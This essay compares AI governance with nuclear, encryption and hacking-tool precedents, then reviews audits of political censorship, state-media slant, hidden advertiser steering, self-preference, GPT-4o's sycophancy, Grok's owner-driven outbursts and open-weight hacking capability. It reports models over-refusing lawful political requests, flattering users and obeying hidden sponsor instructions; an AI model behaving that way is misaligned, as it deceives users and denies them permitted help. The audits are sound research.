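Private companies did not ask the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for more caution, and they opposed some of the safety requirements it imposed. One utility executive compared its licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition. Manufacturers had experience of running plants of about 200 megawatts but were soon designing plants of 1,000 megawatts. In 1957 a General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a reactor near Chicago unless the government helped to insure the industry. Congress agreed to provide $500 million of cover on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. The AEC's record is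 therefore a better argument against having one body both promote and regulate nuclear power than against state regulation.

Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. In a 1947 memo quoted by Deseret News (1994), the AEC ordered staff to classify documents about experiments on humans if the documents might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The experiments included injecting patients with plutonium. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* found that AEC officials said publicly that secrecy should be limited to national security, but privately cited public relations and legal liability as reasons for it. The committee, which President Clinton had set up, judged that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995).

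The Atomic Energy Commission's real motives for secrecy did not become public for almost fifty years. That is a reason to be suspicious when officials cite security for keeping the 2026 framework for reviewing AI models secret, though it is not evidence that they are hiding anything embarrassing.

President Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that the law created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate agency for energy research. Safety was only one reason for the split. Nixon had wanted a new agency partly to speed up licensing during the energy crisis. Accidents continued under the independent regulator. In 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together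 and passed it on.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. AI companies now have a similar dual role, because they sell their models and run many of the tests that determine whether the models are safe to sell. A government that owned shares in those companies, or cared mostly about beating China, would have much the same conflict of interest. However, the AEC had its own national laboratories and decades of expertise. Private investors paid for most of the work of developing frontier models, so officials depend on the companies to explain the models.

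### Encryption and export controls

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments once had most of the expertise, but by the 1990s academics and companies had plenty of their own. The United States still classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and then dropped the case without charging him. US export rules required a licence for code on a floppy disk but not for the same code in a book, so PGP's supporters printed the code, took the books to Europe and scanned them.

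In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while government agencies kept spare keys so that investigators could listen in. A year later, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and still encrypt their calls. Hardly anyone bought the chips. According to The Register, Blaze later recalled that each chip was expensive and that flaws in the hardware would have been hard to fix. The Register also reported that some of the Clipper team had been so alarmed that they secretly warned the project's opponents.

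Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules on encryption in court. The State Department had told him that he needed a licence to publish the program, and at first that he also needed one for his academic paper about it. On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority found that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" over who could publish. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

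The court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing could take place, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The court sent the case back to a lower court in April 2000. Bernstein got much of what he wanted, but the case did not set a binding precedent.

A State Department official had warned the court that the spread of encryption would let foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages from the United States. The warning was partly right, since criminals do use encryption. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes officials again looking for ways to preserve access to encrypted messages. A few months later the FBI tried to force Apple to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, a dispute that Brookings' *A brief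 history of U.S. encryption policy* traces to the arguments of the 1990s. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much information they lost to encryption.

The warning left out the benefits of strong encryption for everyone else. Banks, shops, hospitals and governments now rely on it. The export controls also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak encryption that companies had built in the 1990s to comply with the controls.

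Some critics argue that wide access to encryption also did harm, because it made online commerce possible and so helped companies collect huge amounts of personal data. Bernstein rejects this on the cr.yp.to blog (2024), pointing out that internet commerce was already booming by 1999, while the controls were still in place. The timing weakens the critics' argument, though weaker encryption might still have slowed the later growth of online shopping.

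The suspension of Fable 5 also relied on export controls and restricted foreigners inside the United States. But Anthropic might struggle to use Bernstein's argument. The court protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and users of a hosted model never receive them.

A single student could write an encryption program, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a government has far fewer developers to watch. Once a company publishes a model's weights, though, they can spread as PGP did. The harm could also be different in kind, because encryption mostly hides information, while a capable model can help someone break into a hospital's computers.

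### EternalBlue

The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows, built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it, and reportedly used the tool for five years (IBTimes UK, *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*). Microsoft did not know about the flaw during that time, so it could not fix it.

The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tool EternalBlue, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other NSA tools in a form that even inexperienced hackers could use.

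On 12 May criminals or spies used one of the stolen tools to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and some estimates put the worldwide damage at more than $8 billion. According to Fortune (2017), the US government later blamed North Korea. NotPetya, which spread in June using two of the stolen tools, did more harm by some estimates. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion and blamed Russia's military.

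Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called WannaCry another example of why governments should not stockpile software flaws. American officials replied that they disclose most of the flaws they find, and in November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding which flaws to keep secret. Microsoft, however, had written the faulty software, and a fix had been available for two months before WannaCry. Many organisations had not installed it, and millions of computers were still vulnerable at the end of 2018.

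The risk that a hacking tool will be stolen depends on how long an agency keeps it as well as how well the agency guards it. Suppose an agency has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing a tool. Over five years, the chance of losing it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The agency might reasonably keep the flaw that the tool exploits secret for one urgent operation, but the case for secrecy gets weaker each year unless the intelligence gained is very valuable.

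The NSA's loss of EternalBlue shows that even an agency with great technical skill can lose a dangerous tool. Under the June 2026 order, companies can give the government early access to AI models. If the NSA keeps copies of the weights, its record does not support the assumption that they are safer there than with the company.

Model weights are harder to steal unnoticed than hacking tools because the files are much larger. The April leak contained less than 300 megabytes of files, according to Snopes (2017), while the weights of a large model can be more than a thousand times larger. But Microsoft could make EternalBlue useless on any computer whose owner installed the fix, whereas an AI company cannot change a stolen copy of its model. Defenders would have to repair every weakness that the model might find. A stolen model does, however, go out of date within a year or two as better ones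 appear.

### Equifax and other corporate failures

Companies have suffered comparable failures. In 2017, the year EternalBlue leaked, hackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax. Equifax had failed to install a software fix available since March, and the hackers were in its systems from May until late July. The company waited about six weeks after discovering the breach before telling the public. American prosecutors later charged four members of China's military with the theft.

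Equifax lost people's records, so its breach is a better comparison for a company's general security than for the custody of a weapon. The theft from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, is a closer comparison for custody, though it did much less damage. In 2015 hackers published the company's internal files, including undisclosed software flaws that criminals soon began to use. The American security company FireEye handled a similar loss better in 2020, when it announced the theft of the tools it used to test its clients' defences and published ways to detect them.

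These examples give little reason to think that companies are safer custodians than governments, but they do show that the company was easier to hold liable afterwards. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal and state authorities, while WannaCry's victims had no realistic way to make the NSA pay. A settlement that large should encourage other companies to take more care, although it could not restore the privacy of Equifax's victims.

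### Choosing a comparison

| | Nuclear weapons | 1990s encryption | EternalBlue | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical scarcity** | Uranium and plutonium are hard to obtain | None | None | Advanced chips are scarce |
| **Cost of copying** | Low for a design, very high for a bomb | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for weights |
| **Who paid for it** | Governments | Individuals, universities and companies | Government | Mostly private investors |
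| **Capable actors** | One country in 1945, nine today | Anyone with the right training | A few agencies before the leak, thousands of hackers after it | A handful of companies, many more users if weights are public |

Frontier models are like nuclear weapons in that few organisations can build them, since few have the chips and money. Once someone publishes a model's weights, however, others can copy it at little cost, as they could the encryption program PGP. People who favour state control can therefore emphasise the cost of building a model, while those who favour wide access can emphasise how easily it spreads.

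*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main guide. It argues that the risks are similar in scale and that AI researchers already understand ideas such as deterrence. It sets aside telecommunications standards and chemical weapons treaties because using several comparisons would fragment the argument. Readers know what the paper has left out, but a familiar comparison isn't more likely to be right just because it is easier to follow.

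Hatz defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that history can be useful even when two technologies differ greatly. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed that an international body take control of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it expected it to preserve America's lead. An American plan for joint control of AI could fail for the same reason, even if model weights are unlike uranium.

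The theft of EternalBlue shows that intelligence agencies don't always keep their weapons safe, and PGP shows that a "munition" can spread freely without catastrophe. But these cases help little in estimating how often either outcome occurs, because the public hears about the tool that hackers stole and seldom about the ones an agency guarded successfully or the flaws it quietly reported. To compare governments with companies, researchers would need to know how many dangerous secrets each had held, for how long, and how many they had lost. Both keep most of that information private.

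## Tests of model answers: traces of political and commercial influence

Companies and agencies cannot hide the answers of a model that the public uses, so anyone can put the same question to several models, or ask one model in two languages, and count the differences. Researchers have done this many times since 2025 because a steward can let everybody use a model and still shape its answers.

### An audit of Chinese censorship, step by step

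China requires its AI companies to restrict political content, so Chinese models are the obvious place to look for a government's influence. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models with five American ones, using versions from 2023 and 2025. They worked as follows:

1. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics. The topics came from events that censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked one by one.
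2. They put every question to each model in up to 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and, for all but one model, in English.
3. They counted refusals by searching short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This count agreed with human judgement more than 90 per cent of the time.
4. They measured the length of the answers and checked how many were completely wrong.
5. They picked out 30 milder questions, on topics that a censored Chinese search engine still covers, and compared the models on those alone.

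When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. The difference in error rates was less consistent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with about 8 per cent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which did no worse than the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

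The two languages and the milder questions help to separate censorship from other causes. The models refused less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese-language training text does not explain most of the refusals. Lower capability does not seem to explain them either, because the gap between Chinese and American models mostly disappeared on the milder questions.

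ChatGLM refused least often of the Chinese models, and its developers released the tested version before China's rules took effect in August 2023. This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness just as well. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation was the cause, because Chinese and American companies also differ in their data, staff and customers.

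### Changing only the city names

A better test changes one detail and keeps everything else the same. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

| Requests refused, in English | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
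|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities, pointing the user to official channels instead. General caution about petitions does not explain the difference, since it would have led the model to refuse the Canadian request too.

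The American models showed a smaller version of the same pattern, although their makers do not answer to a Chinese regulator. If whatever affected them affected the Chinese models equally, it would explain about 23 points of the 62-point gap between China and the foreign country. Something particular to Chinese developers would explain the other 39 or so. Regulation is the most likely cause, but training data that only those developers use could also contribute.

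The Chinese models' refusals resembled the work of China's human censors, who, according to earlier research, tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress attempts to organise people. The models refused 33 per cent of requests to express an opinion and 60 per cent of requests to organise others. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 24 per cent of requests to express an opinion and 54 per cent of requests to organise others. Training a model only to praise the government would not produce that result.

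The models were also less selective than the censors, since they refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Blocking too much may be safer for a company, because regulators punish it for what it lets through.

Such audits can be fragile. In one comparison in this study, Liu and colleagues asked whether Chinese models were especially strict about political requests, compared with other harmful requests, and found an extra gap of 18 points. But they had only eight models, and when they tried every way of dividing them into two groups of four, about a quarter of the divisions gave a gap at least as large. Leaving out two permissive American models made the gap disappear.

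Refusals are also an imperfect measure of censorship. In Chinese, 23 per cent of the Chinese models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 per cent in English. An audit that counted only open refusals would miss most of these. It could also overcount censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that some apparent refusals occur because the model doesn't know the politician in question.

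*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes another check, which is to remove the political content from a request and ask again. If the model then helps, the original request was probably never dangerous. This check would also be useful with American models, since their makers usually describe refusals as safety measures.

### Refusals by American models

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online speech, tested ten models, most of them American. Testers in Australia asked for protest flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. According to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the models refused 34 per cent of the requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 per cent of those about freer countries.

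The averages hide large differences between models. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and produced all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material about any country. Five requests per leader is a small sample, but the results show that a company can build a model without this double standard.

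Nobody knows what caused it in the other models. A model might have learned foreign speech laws from its training text, or its developer might have taught it to keep users out of trouble. Caution would be reasonable if it protected a protester in Bangkok from prison, but it makes little sense for a user in Australia.

Asking the models about their behaviour does not establish whether political pressure shaped it. Some of them cited a general rule against criticising named leaders, then criticised Trump or King Charles III without mentioning the rule. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. The Board wants companies to publish the government requests they receive, which would be much better evidence of political pressure.

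### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a model without contacting its developer, by filling the web with its own articles. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They looked for long passages that overlapped with newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted or with articles from a Communist Party study app.

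More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

To test whether Chinese state media changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Meta's Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80 per cent of the time. After 64,000 articles, it called China democratic, while the original model called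 it autocratic. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects.

This is better evidence of a cause than any comparison of finished models, because the researchers controlled what went into the training. But Llama 2 is small and old, and commercial developers do not reveal what text they use or how they correct for its effects.

For commercial models, the team had to rely on comparing answers in different languages. It asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question about half the time, so the Chinese answers were not simply more polite. The effect was stronger in the larger models GPT-4o and Claude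 Opus than in smaller ones, though another AI model judged the answers in that comparison.

The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language when the country had less press freedom. CEPA describes a small European audit in which DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine accurately in English and Ukrainian but endorsed some Kremlin talking points in Russian.

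These tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones have probably absorbed such text too. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the study, wrote on his website that current models complete memorised phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates. The danger is greatest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur, the language of a minority that China has detained in large numbers.

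The slant could arise without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intending it, and Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. Changing a model's owner would not remove the slant, because an American state laboratory that trained on the same web pages would get the same result.

### A government testing a rival's models

In September 2025 the American testing centre, CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

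A model can repeat four times as many of the narratives as its rivals and still repeat only a small share of them. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated 5 per cent of the narratives in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. An English-speaking programmer might never notice, while a Chinese speaker reading about politics would be more exposed.

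The centre then tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. These figures are not comparable with the DeepSeek results, because the questions had changed.

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, had a political interest in the DeepSeek results. Its secretary, Lutnick, announced them as proof that "American AI dominates". This interest does not make the results wrong, and independent researchers have found similar censorship. But the test covered only Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it could not have shown whether an American model repeats misleading claims from Washington. A government that tests models for propaganda also chooses which results to publish. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek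 V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers ability and cost but contains no censorship results.

### American rules on ideological bias

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it listed diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. Companies could meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions given to a model and the tests run on it.

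The order responded to a real problem. Google had already stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after users published historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive ones. A government may also reasonably refuse to pay for a model that distorts history. But because the order takes its example of bias from only one side of politics, companies can easily guess which answers to change. The order formally covers only what agencies buy, but a company that finds it expensive to maintain two versions might change the one it sells to everybody.

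The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed a policy statement on 1 July 2026. In it, the FTC argued that an AI company may be deceiving its customers if it distorts a model's answers for ideological reasons without telling them. The policy would apply to products for the public as well as to government contracts.

The proposal defines steering broadly enough to include configuring a model to avoid controversial topics or to limit the company's legal exposure, according to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*. A company that does this would have to tell users prominently, not just in its terms of service. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the FTC also lists profit and the wish to shape public opinion as possible motives, so the same reasoning could also apply to hidden advertising.

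Much of the argument concerns discrimination. According to CNA's *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, the FTC warned that a company might break federal law by complying with a Colorado law against discriminatory AI decisions. Tech Policy Press points out that the original Colorado law required protections against discrimination but did not expressly require anyone to build in an ideology. Colorado has since replaced that law.

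In its comment to the FTC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, argued that the proposed policy would itself restrain speech according to viewpoint, and that the required disclaimers would force companies to speak. The objection is serious because the FTC would have to decide which answers are accurate before it could call others distorted. A rule that required companies to disclose every deliberate slant, whatever its politics, would be easier to defend.

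There is little evidence that the American rules have changed any model. In July 2026, a year after the procurement order, The Washington Post found that most leading chatbots leaned left, ChatGPT the most, according to SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias*. Gemini balanced liberal and conservative positions in 90 per cent of its answers. On the Post's measure, the order had evidently not produced neutral models by then. But showing whether the models had changed would require more than a single test. Someone would have to put the same questions to each company's models from before and after the order.

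Officials in both China and the United States can punish a company for its model's political answers, though China has gone much further. A company that fears punishment may change those answers more than the rules require.

### Advertising and self-promotion

Businesses that build services on a model can give it instructions that customers don't see, such as to favour a sponsor. Researchers tested this on 23 models with a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A mildly worded instruction was enough to make most of the models recommend the more expensive flight.

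*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials of each set-up, and got similar results. It also found that users could defend themselves by adding a short request for a comparison table, which cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models and to zero in OpenAI's.

The researchers wrote the sponsor's instructions themselves, so their results show that models will obey an advertiser, but not how often companies ask them to. A customer who doesn't know that a recommendation is an advertisement has little reason to ask for a table.

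A company might also train its model to favour its own interests. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested for this by asking models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. The question appeared in a post that tagged one AI company or none. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 per cent higher when the post tagged Anthropic, its maker. GPT-5.5's estimate did not change when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9 per cent lower when the post tagged Google.

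Accidents of training seem to explain these mixed results better than companies deliberately training their models to exaggerate the companies' prospects, since deliberate training should have produced results that mostly leaned in the same direction. One company could still have done it on purpose.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found much stronger favouritism and traced it to the identity that the researchers had just given each model. Models favoured the company associated with that identity, even if the identity was false. When told that they were an invented model called Kingo, they favoured its maker, Ramp AI, which was also fictitious. This suggests that the favouritism does not depend on who actually developed the model. It could still help the real developer, because companies usually tell a model its own name.

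Small biases are hard for anyone outside the company to detect. If a model recommended its maker's product in 55 per cent of close cases when a fair model would do so in 50 per cent, an auditor would need to ask about 400 questions before the gap was twice the usual random variation. The 62-point gap in the experiment with city names would show up after about a dozen. But even a 5-point advantage across a billion users could be worth a great deal of money.

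### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and has since explained what went wrong.

In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened another that had kept flattery in check.

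Before OpenAI released the update, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, so it relied on the quantitative results and went ahead.

The profit motive seems to have caused this without anyone planning to deceive customers. Pleased users come back, so a company has good reason to train on their approval. Economic theory suggests that competition protects the kinds of quality buyers notice, but here the buyers liked what was bad for them, at least in the short trial. The explanation comes from OpenAI alone, but it is more believable than most company statements because OpenAI admits overriding its testers' doubts.

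### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on Musk's social network, X. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company then published the instructions so outsiders could see future changes.

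In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after xAI had changed its instructions to make it less politically correct. The company apologised and removed the change. Days later, users of the new Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a contested question. The company changed the instructions again to tell Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

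Profit does not explain these episodes well, since few advertisers want to appear beside praise for Hitler, and there is no evidence that a government ordered any of them. Musk, xAI's owner, had often repeated the claims about South Africa, so his opinions are a plausible cause of the May change, but xAI never publicly named the person who made it. His views were also hard to separate from state politics that month, because he was still advising President Trump, who had made similar claims.

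Grok 4's searches are clearer evidence of an owner's influence than the other two episodes, because users could see the model looking up Musk's opinions. But xAI might not have intended these searches. A model with information about its owner could infer that the owner's views matter, much as the models in the self-preference experiment favoured whichever maker had just been named as theirs.

### Finding the influence and undoing it

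An influence does the most damage when users cannot see it and it is hard to remove. By that standard, state media in the training data is more troubling than Grok's outbursts, which the public noticed within hours.

| Influence | How outsiders can find it | How someone can undo it | Whether open weights help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals to satisfy a government | Matched questions reveal large gaps quickly | The developer can retrain the model, if the government allows it | Yes, users can retrain their own copy |
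| State media in training data | Comparing languages gives hints, and public datasets give better evidence | Very hard in a finished model | Only a little, though researchers can run experiments |
| Hidden advertising | Repeated tests can find a strong bias but may miss a weak one | The company can delete the instruction at once | Yes, users can write their own instructions |
| Flattery learned from ratings | Users notice extreme cases | The company can restore the old version | Partly, users can keep an older version |
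| An owner's instructions | Strange answers reveal clumsy changes | The company can reverse them in hours | Yes, unless the owner's views are in the weights |

Open weights help most when the influence comes from instructions or filters that a host adds to a model, because a private copy runs without them. Restrictions that the developer trained into the weights are in every copy, and removing them takes further training.

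Censorship may be fairly easy to undo. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the American company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it had a commercial interest in this result because it sells customised models to businesses.

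A slant from the training data is harder to remove. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily undo the effect of particular texts without damaging the model. Users can partly protect themselves by asking in a second language, but only if they speak one and suspect a problem.

Open weights also let researchers look for causes. The experiment with scripted news was possible because Meta had published Llama 2's weights, and nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could have run it on Claude or GPT-4o. But as Albergotti points out, if people can retrain a model this easily to remove its censorship, they can also remove its safeguards against hacking.

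## Measurements of open-weight models and decentralised training

Anyone who wants to retrain a model, or keep working after a company or government withdraws a hosted one, needs an open-weight model worth running. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's main Chinese rivals are Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which makes the GLM models, DeepSeek, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December.

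### Counting the months

Raschka measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo had 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

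Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the best open-weight model so far and then the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as level if it won at least 5 per cent of these comparisons. Under this generous rule, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

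The gap also looks bigger when measured in points than in months. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

All these figures depend on which tests go into the index. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

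The American testing centre, CAISI, got a similar result when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The individual scores vary much more than that average suggests:

| Test (score out of 100) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
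|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths, public | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions, public | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language, private | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks from known software flaws, public | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The first two tests, in maths and science, are too easy to separate the models, so similar scores on them don't show that the gap has closed. On the harder tests, GLM-5.2 scored roughly half as much as GPT-5.5, whether or not the questions were public.

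The choice of index also affects comparisons of the newest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind on the index Raschka used. On another index from the same firm, which had recently added harder tests, Kimi scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Every estimate leaves out closed companies' unreleased models, so the gap between what the public can download and what a few companies hold is larger than any of these figures.

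Even so, three to ten months is short enough to matter for the argument over who should control access. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed its score by 4 November. If officials had made their June suspension of Fable 5 permanent, they would have kept that level of general ability from the public for less than five months. (They might have gained a little longer if Chinese developers learn from the answers of hosted American models, as many people in the industry believe and several of those developers deny.)

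### Hacking and biology

Governments worry less about a model's general ability than about specific abilities such as hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on hacking alone, using 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the best closed models on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the long ones. Open-weight models had lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

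A lag of this size can mean a large gap in ability when the skill is improving fast. The research firm Lyptus estimates that the length of hacking task AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also estimates that open-weight models are 5.7 months behind closed ones, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. So when the best closed models could complete a three-hour task with a 50% success rate, the best open-weight model could complete a task of about an hour and a half at the same rate.

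Using more computation on a task can make up some of the difference. When Lyptus let one closed model, GPT-5.3 Codex, use five times as much text to work out its answers, the task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the usual rate. Open-weight models are cheap to run, so an attacker could buy extra attempts instead of a better model. But this works only if the model keeps making progress. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled.

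An average lag also hides the sudden arrival of some abilities. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known software flaws. The best outcome for an attacker is to be able to run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have got those results.

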